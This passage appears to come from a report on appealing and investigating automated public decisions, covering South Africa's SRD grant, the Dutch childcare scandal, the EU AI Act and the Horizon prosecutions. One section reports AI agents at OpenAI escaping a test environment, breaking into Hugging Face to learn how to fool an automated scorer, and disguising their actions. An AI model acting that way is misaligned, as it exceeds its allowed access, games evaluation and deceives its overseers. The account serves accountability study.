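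The automated bank check takes no account of what a deposit was for. Two lawyers writing in Daily Maverick give the example of an unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral. The money passes through her account, the system treats it as her own, and SASSA refuses the grant.

The regulations did not let an applicant produce the funeral bill, which an appeal officer could have used to clear this up. Twala (2025) sets out the appeal rules in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, a judgment of the High Court in Pretoria. An applicant had 90 days to appeal on the electronic platform to an independent tribunal, whose members the minister appointed, and could not submit any evidence or information that SASSA had not received with the application. The application form had no place for extra information, so the applicant could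 not explain the deposit at either stage.

The appeal could only repeat the first decision with the same data, so even independent and careful people deciding it would have lacked the one fact that mattered. The state conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing with further evidence.

Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges*, reports the applicants' claim that 99% of appeals fail and that 33% of database checks wrongly exclude people. If the tribunal can't receive evidence that would show a mistake, the 99% failure rate doesn't prove that SASSA's decisions were nearly always right. The rate also doesn't show on its own that many refusals were wrong.

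The applicants relied in the High Court on a 2021 report that estimated a false rejection rate of 35% from database errors, or 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. Its researchers inferred this from how often people change jobs and from the unemployment data being one to two years old. The estimate is a reasonable warning, but nobody had checked the 13 million cases. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable.

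It is also hard to say how many people the automated checks excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the new digital application process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so some people would have lost the grant however SASSA checked them. The government raised the limit to R624 after another court case.

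On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala declared the bank and database checks invalid and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which would leave out the funeral money. To fix the appeal process, he deleted the word "not" from the regulation, so that applicants may submit new evidence.

The state argued that a wider appeal could correct wrongful exclusions made by the checks. The judge did not think this would be enough, because the delay between application and appeal would harm applicants, who need the money for food. His reasoning is persuasive for a monthly grant, since even a three-month appeal costs the applicant R1,110 in the meantime.

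He was more cautious about public spending. He found the amount of the grant and the income limit unconstitutional, but left ministers to plan new ones, because courts have no expertise in budgets.

In March 2025 the judge gave the state leave to appeal, allAfrica reported. Under South African law an appeal normally suspends the order, so applicants have had little immediate benefit from their victory. SASSA was still checking bank accounts every month when the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026.

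GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* describes that hearing. Gilbert Marcus, counsel for the Treasury, said expanding the grant could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, and that a system handling millions of applications needs safeguards and some compromises. The judges pressed him and SASSA's counsel about people who can't afford a phone. Jason Brickhill, for the applicants, answered that a government that wants to pay fewer people should change the eligibility rules openly instead of relying on checks that exclude people arbitrarily.

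Counsel for SASSA, Herman van Eeden, warned that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He has a point about the first check, because the system holds about 15 million people, and SASSA would need some 18,000 staff to spend ten minutes a month on each of them. The argument is much weaker for appeals, where staff would look only at people who had objected. Van Eeden also said that applicants excluded because of outdated data could appeal and have their information corrected. That is possible only if the appeal accepts new information, which the regulations before the High Court forbade.

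South Africa also has a data protection rule on automated decisions, section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act. The lawyers writing in Daily Maverick, whose centre represented an outside organisation assisting the court, read it as guaranteeing human intervention. Its wording refers to a chance to make representations and enough information about the logic behind the decision. The appeal judges could decide how much a person must be able to do with those representations.

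The court had not yet ruled by late November 2026. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the government was delaying a permanent income support policy until the ruling and had extended the existing grant until March 2028.

### Tribunals, courts and private bodies

These routes differ in who decides and what the winner gets.

| Route | Who decides | What the decision can do | Usual weakness |
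|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration | Staff of the organisation | Change anything the organisation could have decided | The organisation judges its own work |
| Independent tribunal | Judges or specialists from outside | Often replace the decision, with binding force | Long waits |
| Court | Judges | Annul a decision, and sometimes the rule behind it | High cost, and the case may go back to the agency |
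| Private dispute body | A certified or contracted organisation | Depends on the law or contract, and may be only advice | The loser may ignore it |

If a platform removes a user's post or account, Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the user take the dispute to a private out-of-court body certified by a national regulator. The body must normally decide within 90 days, and the user pays a small fee or nothing. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision.

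The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Some reversals are weak evidence that the platform was wrong, because Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, has decided for users by default where a platform did not supply the disputed content. The bodies' incentives also need watching. Their income comes mainly from platform fees, but users choose which body to approach, so a body known for siding with users could attract more cases and earn more. Still, a user with a blocked account has little to lose by trying one, since few people would sue over a deleted post.

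Appeals work differently in the United States under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover, mostly to people over 65. A patient whose plan refuses to authorise a treatment first asks the plan to reconsider. If the plan upholds its refusal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. The patient doesn't have to file a second appeal, so a tired or ill person is less likely to drop out at that stage. British benefit claimants would gain from the same rule, although the tribunal's queue would grow.

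Few patients take even the first step of an appeal. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, analysed about 53 million authorisation decisions that these plans made in 2024. The plans wholly or partly refused some 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 11.5% of the refusals, and the plans reversed nearly 81% of those. In total, the plans reversed roughly 380,000 refusals and left 3.7 million in place.

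The 81% covers only refusals that were appealed, though critics often take it as the share of all refusals that are wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and some win because a doctor sends a missing document, in which case the refusal may have been correct on the original file. But many patients with equally strong cases may not know that they can appeal. Even if every appeal decision was right, the error rate for all refusals could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, to 98%, if all of them were. The figures also don't separate refusals that software proposed from those that staff made alone.

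### 90 successful appeals and 910 wrong debts

The invented agency sent 3,850 debt notices after the quick review, and 1,000 of them were wrong. Suppose 10% of the wrongly charged people appeal, and 2% of the 2,850 people charged correctly. That makes 100 + 57 = 157 appeals. The appeal officer cancels 90 debts, all of them wrong, so 57% of the appeals succeed.

The actual error rate was 26%. A journalist who took the 57% as the share of wrong notices would report more than twice that rate. A manager might say that only 90 of the 3,850 notices, or 2%, turned out to be wrong, which would be much too low. And 910 people still owe money they should not owe.

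The success rate can also stay the same while outcomes for claimants change a great deal, and it can fall while those outcomes get worse. All four rows below start from the same 1,000 wrong notices.

| Situation | Wrongly charged people who appeal | Others who appeal | Successful appeals | Success rate | Wrong debts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 57 | 90 | 57% | 910 |
| Appealing becomes five times as common in both groups | 500 | 285 | 450 | 57% | 550 |
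| Most wrongly charged people give up | 20 | 57 | 18 | 23% | 982 |
| The officer may not look at new evidence | 100 | 57 | 2 | 1% | 998 |

The agency could reach the second row by putting a simple appeal form in every envelope, but its success rate would not reflect the 360 extra corrections. A confusing form might put it in the third row, and a report to its board could present the fall from 57% to 23% as better decision-making. The bottom row resembles the appeal system the South African applicants described.

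To find out how many notices are wrong, the agency has to check a random sample of them, as the auditor did. It should also give a sample of dismissed appeals to a second officer who hasn't seen the result, because the success rate doesn't measure how well the appeal officer works either. In the first row of the table, he dismissed 67 appeals, and 10 of those people owed nothing, so about 15% of his dismissals were wrong.

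Appeals are more useful as a source of information about particular faults. Combined payroll entries like the cleaner's caused 800 of the month's 5,000 flags, and 640 of those were wrong. If reviewers caught these errors at the same rate as others, 472 notices went out because of such entries, 320 of them wrong. At the usual rates, 32 of those 320 people would appeal and about 29 would win. If the appeal officer recognises the pattern after the first few appeals and the agency then rechecks all 472 notices, it can find the other 291 wrong debts without waiting for complaints.

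He usually can't order this recheck, but he can describe the fault in his reasons and send it to a named person at the agency, with the claim numbers and a date for a reply. He should also keep a list of what he has reported. If combined payroll entries still appear in his appeals three months later, the list will show who was told about them and when.

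## Investigating a system after it has caused harm

For three months, the invented agency's appeal officer has been reporting that the software reads combined payroll entries as a single month's wages, but nobody has fixed the fault. The board now appoints a system investigator to find out why this happened and who was affected.

She starts by preserving evidence, before anyone repairs the software. She copies version 4.2 and its settings, the stored inputs, the reviewers' logs, staff emails and the supplier's records. Meanwhile, the agency stops sending notices based on combined entries so that the delay doesn't harm claimants. Repairing the software first could erase evidence needed to explain the harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI staff rebuilt a server that the company's AI agents had misused, which wiped the messages the agents had left on it.

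Next she builds a timeline of what the software did and what people knew. Suppose an update introduced the fault 14 months ago. A helpline worker recorded it in the third month, the appeal officer reported it in the eleventh, and the agency stopped the notices at the end of the fourteenth. If combined entries caused 320 wrong notices every month, as in the month described earlier, the agency sent 4,480 in total, including 3,520 after the month in which the helpline worker recorded the fault.

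To reproduce the fault, she runs the cleaner's stored data through version 4.2 and gets the original score of 0.81. When she splits the €1,800 entry into two months of €900, the score drops to 0.22. The unsplit entry also scores low in version 4.1, so the update introduced the fault. She repeats the test on a few dozen other files in case something else about this claim affected its score.

Then the investigator has to work out how much of the harm came from the software and how much came from policy and staffing. She can estimate how many wrong notices each possible change would have prevented.

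| Change | Wrong notices a month from combined entries |
|---|---|
| None | 320 |
| Software: split the entries correctly | 0 |
| Staffing: 40 minutes for each review instead of 16.8 | 64 |
| Policy: no notice until a reviewer has seen the payslips | 32 |

On its own, each of the three changes would have prevented 320, 256 and 288 of the 320 wrong notices, respectively. These figures add up to 864 because the changes would have stopped many of the same errors. A manager's question about what percentage of the harm was the software's fault therefore has no correct answer. The investigator can still say which repair is cheapest and which would also catch the next fault.

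### Finding the people who never complained

Appeals have corrected about 400 of the 4,480 wrong debts. The agency would do better to search its own records for combined entries than to invite everyone else to apply for a refund, because people who never opened the first letter may not open a second. The search gives 6,608 notices from the 14 months to recheck. At 40 minutes each, this would take the ten reviewers a little over three months.

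The search will miss any claim where the record is incomplete or the fault took a slightly different form. The investigator therefore checks 300 notices at random from the 47,292 the search left out. If none of them has the fault, she should still report that up to about 1% of the notices left out, or some 470 people, could be affected.

Her list should also include people who have no current debt, such as those who have already repaid, those who gave up a valid claim after a warning letter, and those who died and left an estate. She recommends a remedy for each group, such as a refund, or orders one if she has the power.

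Six months later she picks 200 people from the list and checks whether the money reached their accounts. A letter from the agency saying the refunds are complete isn't enough, because the money may have gone to closed accounts.

### Witnesses who expect punishment

Officer 117 knows why he approved the cleaner's flag in 75 seconds. If the investigation could end in his dismissal, he'll probably say that he followed the manual, and he may bring a lawyer. If nobody can use his answers against him, he might give an explanation far more useful to the next claimant, that the payslip screen takes two minutes to load and his team leader told everyone to skip it.

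Aviation has long taken this approach. Under the international rules for air accidents, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, and it may not apportion blame or liability. Safety boards, the permanent bodies that do this work, usually have some legal protection for what they collect. Dutch law generally keeps statements to the Dutch Safety Board out of court, and American law keeps the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of damages cases.

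People who have lost money or a home often want somebody held responsible, and with good reason. An official who knowingly let incorrect debt notices go out shouldn't escape responsibility because he told an investigator about it. The usual answer is to keep the investigation separate from any criminal or disciplinary inquiry. Prosecutors or employers may still use emails and logs, and question the witness themselves, but they can't use what he said in the protected interview. This protection has to be established in law before the interview, because a manager who promises that "nobody will get into trouble" can't stop a court from ordering her to hand over the notes.

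### Five kinds of investigator

No single body has every power the job needs.

| Body | Power to compel evidence | Independence | Usual speed | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Usually yes, over public bodies | High | Months | No, only recommends |
| Data protection authority | Yes, within data protection law | High by law, though the state sets its budget | Often years | Yes, by orders and fines that a court can overturn |
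| Parliamentary or judicial inquiry | Yes, often under oath | High for a judge; MPs may be examining laws they voted for | Months to years | No |
| Safety board | Yes, within its field | High | A year or more | No, though the recipient may have to reply |
| Journalists | No; they rely on sources and information requests | Free of the organisation, but not of their owners and readers | Days to years | No |

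Of the bodies discussed here, only data protection authorities can make binding decisions, as the Dutch authority did when it fined Uber, but they can't decide whether a benefits rule is too harsh. Inquiries can examine almost anything, but the time they take varies widely. Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission, which investigated an automated debt scheme, reported in under a year, while Britain's Post Office inquiry has taken several years.

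Safety boards are technically skilled and give witnesses the best protection, but most cover only transport. An ombudsman is often the quickest official route to a finding, but the outcome then depends on whether ministers take it seriously.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks it afterwards. During the 2010s, it stopped payments to whole groups of parents on suspicion of fraud. Under an "all or nothing" rule, a parent who had made a small mistake might have to repay everything. Parents found to have acted with malice or gross negligence could not get a payment plan. The administration also used risk profiles that included nationality to choose whom to check. DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that in May 2020 the administration admitted singling out people with dual nationality, 11,000 of whom had faced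 stricter checks.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, the benefits department's senior lawyer, wrote in a memo that its way of stopping payments was unlawful and that at least 300 parents should be compensated. Her office ignored the advice and kept fighting the parents, according to NL Times. Two senior officials later testified that they hadn't known of the memo. One said it had never reached him, and the other couldn't recall reading it. An investigator who wants to know who opened a memo needs the access log, because testimony may not settle the question.

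The National Ombudsman publicly reported in August 2017 that the tax administration had put several hundred families in an impossible position. He was right about those families, but ministers treated their case as isolated and already resolved. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the case to wide attention in September 2018.

Accounts differ on how much ministers understood. According to a government timeline on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official publications site, the scale and seriousness became clear in May or June 2019. Two months earlier, the finance ministry still saw the trouble mostly as poor record-keeping, hasty group action and slow handling of objections. But a parliamentary inquiry found that Eric Wiebes, who had been responsible for the tax administration, was "personally aware" of the group approach and its disproportionate consequences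 from August 2017 (NL Times, 2020). Nobody had counted the people affected, so he may have known the facts without grasping how many there were.

In November 2019 an advisory committee chaired by Piet Hein Donner called the administration's conduct institutionally biased. Its second report, in March 2020, looked beyond the original case and, according to NL Times, found another 1,800 parents who had probably suffered the same or similar treatment. The committee also recognised that the law, applied normally, had put some parents in difficulty. It thought that redoing fifteen years of decisions for them was unfeasible, but that those the law had hit disproportionately should get some help.

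The parliamentary inquiry came next, with hearings under oath. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), extended the criticism to legislators and judges. Parliament had passed a law without a hardship clause, and the administrative courts had upheld the harshest reading of that law until October 2019. The committee had great difficulty reconstructing what ministers had known, because the ministries kept poor records and supplied documents late or incomplete. The cabinet resigned a month after the report.

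This inquiry didn't examine the algorithm, although people often describe the affair as an algorithm scandal. The House wanted a report before Christmas, so the committee had less than six months. Its remit left out the blacklists, the risk profiles, junior officials and the compensation that followed. The data protection authority investigated the use of nationality separately.

This division makes it easy to overlook how the causes combined. Even a perfectly fair risk model would have sent some parents into a system that took back a year's allowance over a small error, and a gentler law would not have stopped people with dual nationality from facing more checks than others. A second parliamentary inquiry examined both problems together in 2024. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* (2024) reports that the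 inquiry held all branches of government responsible and found that the use of data against fraud had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment. The inquiry also admitted that MPs had contributed to the harsh policy and warned that the underlying patterns persisted.

Some of the worst harm took longest to establish, and an investigator who counted only wrong debts would have missed it. A committee under Mariëtte Hamer found that at least 3,532 children from affected families had been taken into care, according to NL Times' *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family separations*. The committee concluded that many would have stayed at home without the problems the tax authority caused.

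### More than ten years to put it right

The Dutch government asked parents to come forward instead of finding them itself. About 69,500 did so by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report on Officiële Bekendmakingen. Those who qualified received at least €30,000. The average payment was about €40,400, and the total passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to figures published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures suggest roughly 42,000 recipients.

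A flat minimum payment let the government pay many people without calculating each loss. The amount was far too much for some and too little for others, so parents with larger losses could claim more, but that process has gone badly. By June 2026 there were more than 20,000 such claims, and the government expected 26,000. The original route for handling them would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament.

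The ministry has opened a quicker route that pays standard amounts, and it aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. In its first six months, the route dealt with just over 500 of the 2,300 parents who had registered. At that rate the other 1,800 would take almost 22 months, but the deadline was then 18 months away. The ministry expects to speed up, but it will also move parents from the old queue to the new route. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court found that even financial penalties for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive.

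If the government meets its target, correction will have taken more than ten years from the ombudsman's report.

There is also a dispute about whether too many parents received compensation. The newspaper NRC claimed in June 2026 that at least 20,000 had received it wrongly. Some of the disputed cases involve parents who lost the allowance because they supposedly never answered a request for documents. The tax administration often couldn't show that it had sent the request, and this lack of proof could count in the parent's favour. Mailing records have since become available.

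The state secretary in charge is Sandra Palmen, who wrote the memo in 2017. She rejects NRC's claim, pointing out that the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied, and that failure to reply was never a separate ground for compensation. To settle this she would have to reassess everybody, which she refuses to do because parents were promised certainty. That seems fair to the parents, though it means nobody will know the true number.

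### Which complaints a regulator investigates

Ministers could dismiss the first Dutch families as an isolated case because nobody had linked them to other families. A regulator that receives complaints from across the country is well placed to find such links if it looks for them.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports receiving 39,721 complaints in 2023/24 and 42,881 the year after. It used to handle them mostly in date order, without a team to pick out the serious ones. In a consultation paper, ICO (2025), it conceded that it could be slow to recognise complaints affecting many people. Since February 2026 it has sorted complaints by criteria listed in its *Data protection framework*, including the level of harm, the number of people affected and the effect on people who need extra support.

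Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and the Open Rights Group, threatened to take the ICO to court over this. According to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, they say the ICO files complaints it rates as low or moderate harm "for information purposes only", without investigating them. They also point out, in Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026), that it issued two fines last year from nearly 40,000 complaints. That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because most complaints wouldn't justify a fine under any regulator. *Cause for complaint* (Erdos, 2025) provides stronger evidence by showing that even reprimands, which have no direct legal effect, have declined significantly since 2023. Erdos thinks organisations may have noticed this and started complying less, driving complaints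 up. His theory is plausible, but he says it needs more work.

The ICO replied that its initial sorting legally counts as an investigation, and that it alone decides how to use its resources. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that complaints were at a record high and that the ICO had to focus on those with the greatest risk of harm. The Court of Appeal gave the ICO some support in *Delo v Information Commissioner* (2023), holding that the regulator doesn't have to decide the merits of every complaint.

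Sorting complaints is better than working through them by date, but the ICO can miss a widespread fault if it judges each complaint alone. The cleaner's €1,240 might well rate as moderate harm. If one in a hundred wrongly charged claimants wrote to the ICO about combined payroll entries, it would receive about three such letters a month, and could file them all without noticing that they described the same fault. So the ICO should regularly search its filed complaints for the same error at the same organisation. It should also fully investigate a sample of them to test whether the sorting works.

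### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

Regulators depend less on complaints if companies have to report harm themselves. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority that supervises such products in the country where it happened. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

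It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This may be the most useful sentence in the article, because many companies would be inclined to install a fix first.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the definition for its vague terms. The word "indirectly" matters for benefits software because the system's part in a harm can still count when a reviewer signed off the debt.

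It is unclear whether the agency's 4,480 wrong debts would count. Nobody died, and a payroll error isn't obviously a breach of fundamental rights, though the debts might count under discrimination law if most had fallen on disabled claimants. A deadline that runs from awareness is also hard to apply to slow harm. The helpline worker knew of the fault in the third month, but the board didn't know until the fourteenth. The European Commission has published draft guidance with practical examples, and will need to cover cases like this.

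Article 73 had a start date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules for those systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 probably has little to apply to before then.

Article 55 separately requires companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It is less clear whether the duty covers a research model that a company never put on the market, and a model of that kind caused a good deal of harm in July 2026.

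### OpenAI, METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack

During a cybersecurity test that month, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

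Two reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's 37-page report covered the whole incident, including the failed safeguards and its planned repairs, and the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page report on how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI set the period the two organisations could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. The organisations took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

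The outsiders spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received three main kinds of evidence:

- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board;
- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, with their unedited reasoning;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators couldn't question the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and they couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI first gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by looking for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. To check how complete it was, they traced 100 random messages back to their authors, and estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any investigator who relies on the investigated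 organisation for records could use the same check.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised, all on a small scale and easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone altered the messages, but they can't rule it out, because the copy was made on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to part of the system that held the messages.

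Nobody could read so much text in six days, so the outsiders had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also one of the two models in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

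The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated from outside OpenAI, found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI also describes this, so the accounts differ partly in emphasis. The difference still affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better wouldn't have stopped agents that could already produce them. Wijk and colleagues also discuss the agents' disguised actions at length, which OpenAI's post doesn't appear to mention.

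OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on the company's responsibility. An internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know what that meant. In a sentence quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the technical report concedes that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The blog post published the same day says they "should have".

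Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents. Without them, a reader can't judge how far the agents strayed.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, and limited them to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, where their private version had over 100. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* at the forum LessWrong objected that such a report "cannot be called independent", because OpenAI could also refuse to invite the investigators next time. Wijk and colleagues had raised a similar concern, writing that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some of their drafting choices, though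 they stand by their conclusions.

The comment goes too far, given how much the outsiders published that embarrassed OpenAI. The more serious limitation is that outsiders examined what the agents did, while OpenAI alone explained why its training had produced such agents, why its monitoring had failed and whether its repairs would work. METR itself had argued that an independent investigation should trace the causes in training and test the planned remedies, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The NTSB also lets manufacturers help gather facts after a crash, because they know the aircraft best, but it can demand their records and it writes the conclusions without them.

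## Giving expert evidence about a machine's output

Suppose the cleaner lost her appeal before anyone traced the payroll fault, and she now takes the invented agency to court. The judge can read a payslip but needs help to decide how often version 4.2 misreads a payroll entry, or whether a score of 0.81 deserves any weight. An expert witness can help with both, and the other side can cross-examine him.

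The cleaner's expert takes six steps:

1. Settle the question. Her lawyers ask him whether the software is "reliable", which is too broad to test. He agrees with them on two narrower questions: did version 4.2 misread her entry, and how often are notices like hers wrong?
2. Disclose interests. He lists his fee, any past work for either side or for the supplier, and anything he has published about the software. His fee must not depend on who wins.
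3. Obtain the material. He needs a working copy of version 4.2, its settings, the cleaner's decision record, the support tickets and the supplier's list of known errors. He asks in writing, so that the judge can see what the agency refused. The record-keeper's certificate tells him that nobody altered the file, but he still has to find out whether the figures in it were right.
4. Test the output. He runs her data again, splits the entry into two months, and tries other explanations for the high score. He also looks for files that would prove his theory wrong.
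5. State the method and its limits, in enough detail for the agency's expert to repeat the tests. This includes what he could not obtain, and where other specialists would disagree with him.
6. Answer to the court before the paying party. If the tests favour the agency, his report has to include them. If he changes his mind before the trial, he tells both sides.

Under English court rules, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay him. In criminal cases he must also disclose anything that could undermine his opinion. The American federal rules contain no such general duty and rely more on cross-examination and on making each side disclose its expert's methods and fees.

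English courts can tell opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they don't, and why. The statement often makes a partisan expert easier to spot, because they concede nothing, even on points the documents settle.

### Facts from an engineer, opinions from an expert

An engineer at the supplier may know the software better than any outsider. He can testify to facts, such as that an update went live on 1 May or that a certain code in the log means the system tried a payment twice. But if he says the system was working properly, or that no fault could explain the figures, he is giving an opinion, and he should meet an expert's duties before a court relies on it.

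In practice, an expert's most important duty is to volunteer the faults he knows about. A factual witness mostly answers lawyers' questions, and a defendant's lawyer can't ask about a fault she has never heard of. An employee can act as an expert if he is open about his position, but he may have to criticise his employer's product in public. The British Post Office prosecuted people for years on evidence from an engineer who gave opinions about his employer's system, without making sure that he met an expert's duties.

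### Gareth Jenkins and the Horizon prosecutions

Fujitsu built the Horizon accounting system for the Post Office, which introduced it in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also brought private prosecutions for theft and false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that these led to more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

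The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that English criminal courts presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office therefore did not have to prove that Horizon worked. Accused subpostmasters had to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of it.

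Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, suggested ways in which the Horizon accounting system might have gone wrong but lacked the data to test most of them. The prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, who told the jury about one old fault and said that in his view it did not explain her losses. About two weeks earlier, he had written a note on a different fault, which made the accounts of some 60 branches differ from the Post Office's own records, but the jury never heard about it. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

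That second fault affected a newer version of Horizon than the one at Misra's branch, so it probably did not cause her shortfall. It still mattered because the prosecution asked the jury to trust the system and the people who vouched for it.

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that Jenkins had failed to disclose faults he knew about, had breached his duties as an expert, and should not give evidence again. The Post Office kept this advice from the people it had convicted until late 2020. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him. If so, the Post Office's lawyers share the blame, because they chose him and drafted or edited some of what he signed. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reported that a police investigation into the scandal was still open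 in June 2026.

### Opposing experts in *Bates v Post Office*

Some 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. Their case finally gave an outside expert enough material to test Horizon. Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, worked through Fujitsu's support tickets and its known error log, a database in which support staff described faults and workarounds. The Post Office had at first resisted handing over the log.

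Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, relied heavily on statistics. He estimated how often faults had affected about three million monthly branch accounts, and concluded they could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser rejected that calculation because the evidence did not support its assumptions. He preferred Coyne's evidence and found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

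Even a correct average would have been weak evidence about the claimants. If a fault corrupted one monthly account in 1,000, Horizon would be right 99.9% of the time, but three million accounts would still contain 3,000 false shortfalls. The Post Office looked for thieves among the branches with shortfalls, so victims of faults were far more common among the people it accused than among subpostmasters in general.

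The experts' joint statement was probably more useful than either man's own conclusions. They agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts. The Post Office had called the system robust for years, but its own expert accepted that there were at least 12 such bugs.

Testing Horizon properly was expensive. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop the subpostmasters proving their case, according to Computer Weekly. It settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to the claimants' legal costs and to the investors who had funded them. Someone with a €1,240 debt could not pay for evidence like Coyne's. She would need other claimants to share the cost, or a court to appoint one expert for both sides.

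### Convictions quashed, and some left standing

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose Horizon's faults, and that prosecuting people in this way was an affront to the conscience of the court. In 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining Horizon convictions by statute, which was unprecedented. Flinders, in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, puts their number at about 900, in addition to more than 100 successful appeals. The lower figure of 700 seems to count only the Post Office's own prosecutions.

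The public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that senior people at the Post Office and Fujitsu had known, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while both organisations maintained that its data were always accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

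Parliament's statute left out people the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had prosecuted. The DWP had taken about 100 subpostmasters to court over benefits fraud with the Post Office's support, and was still reviewing those cases in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

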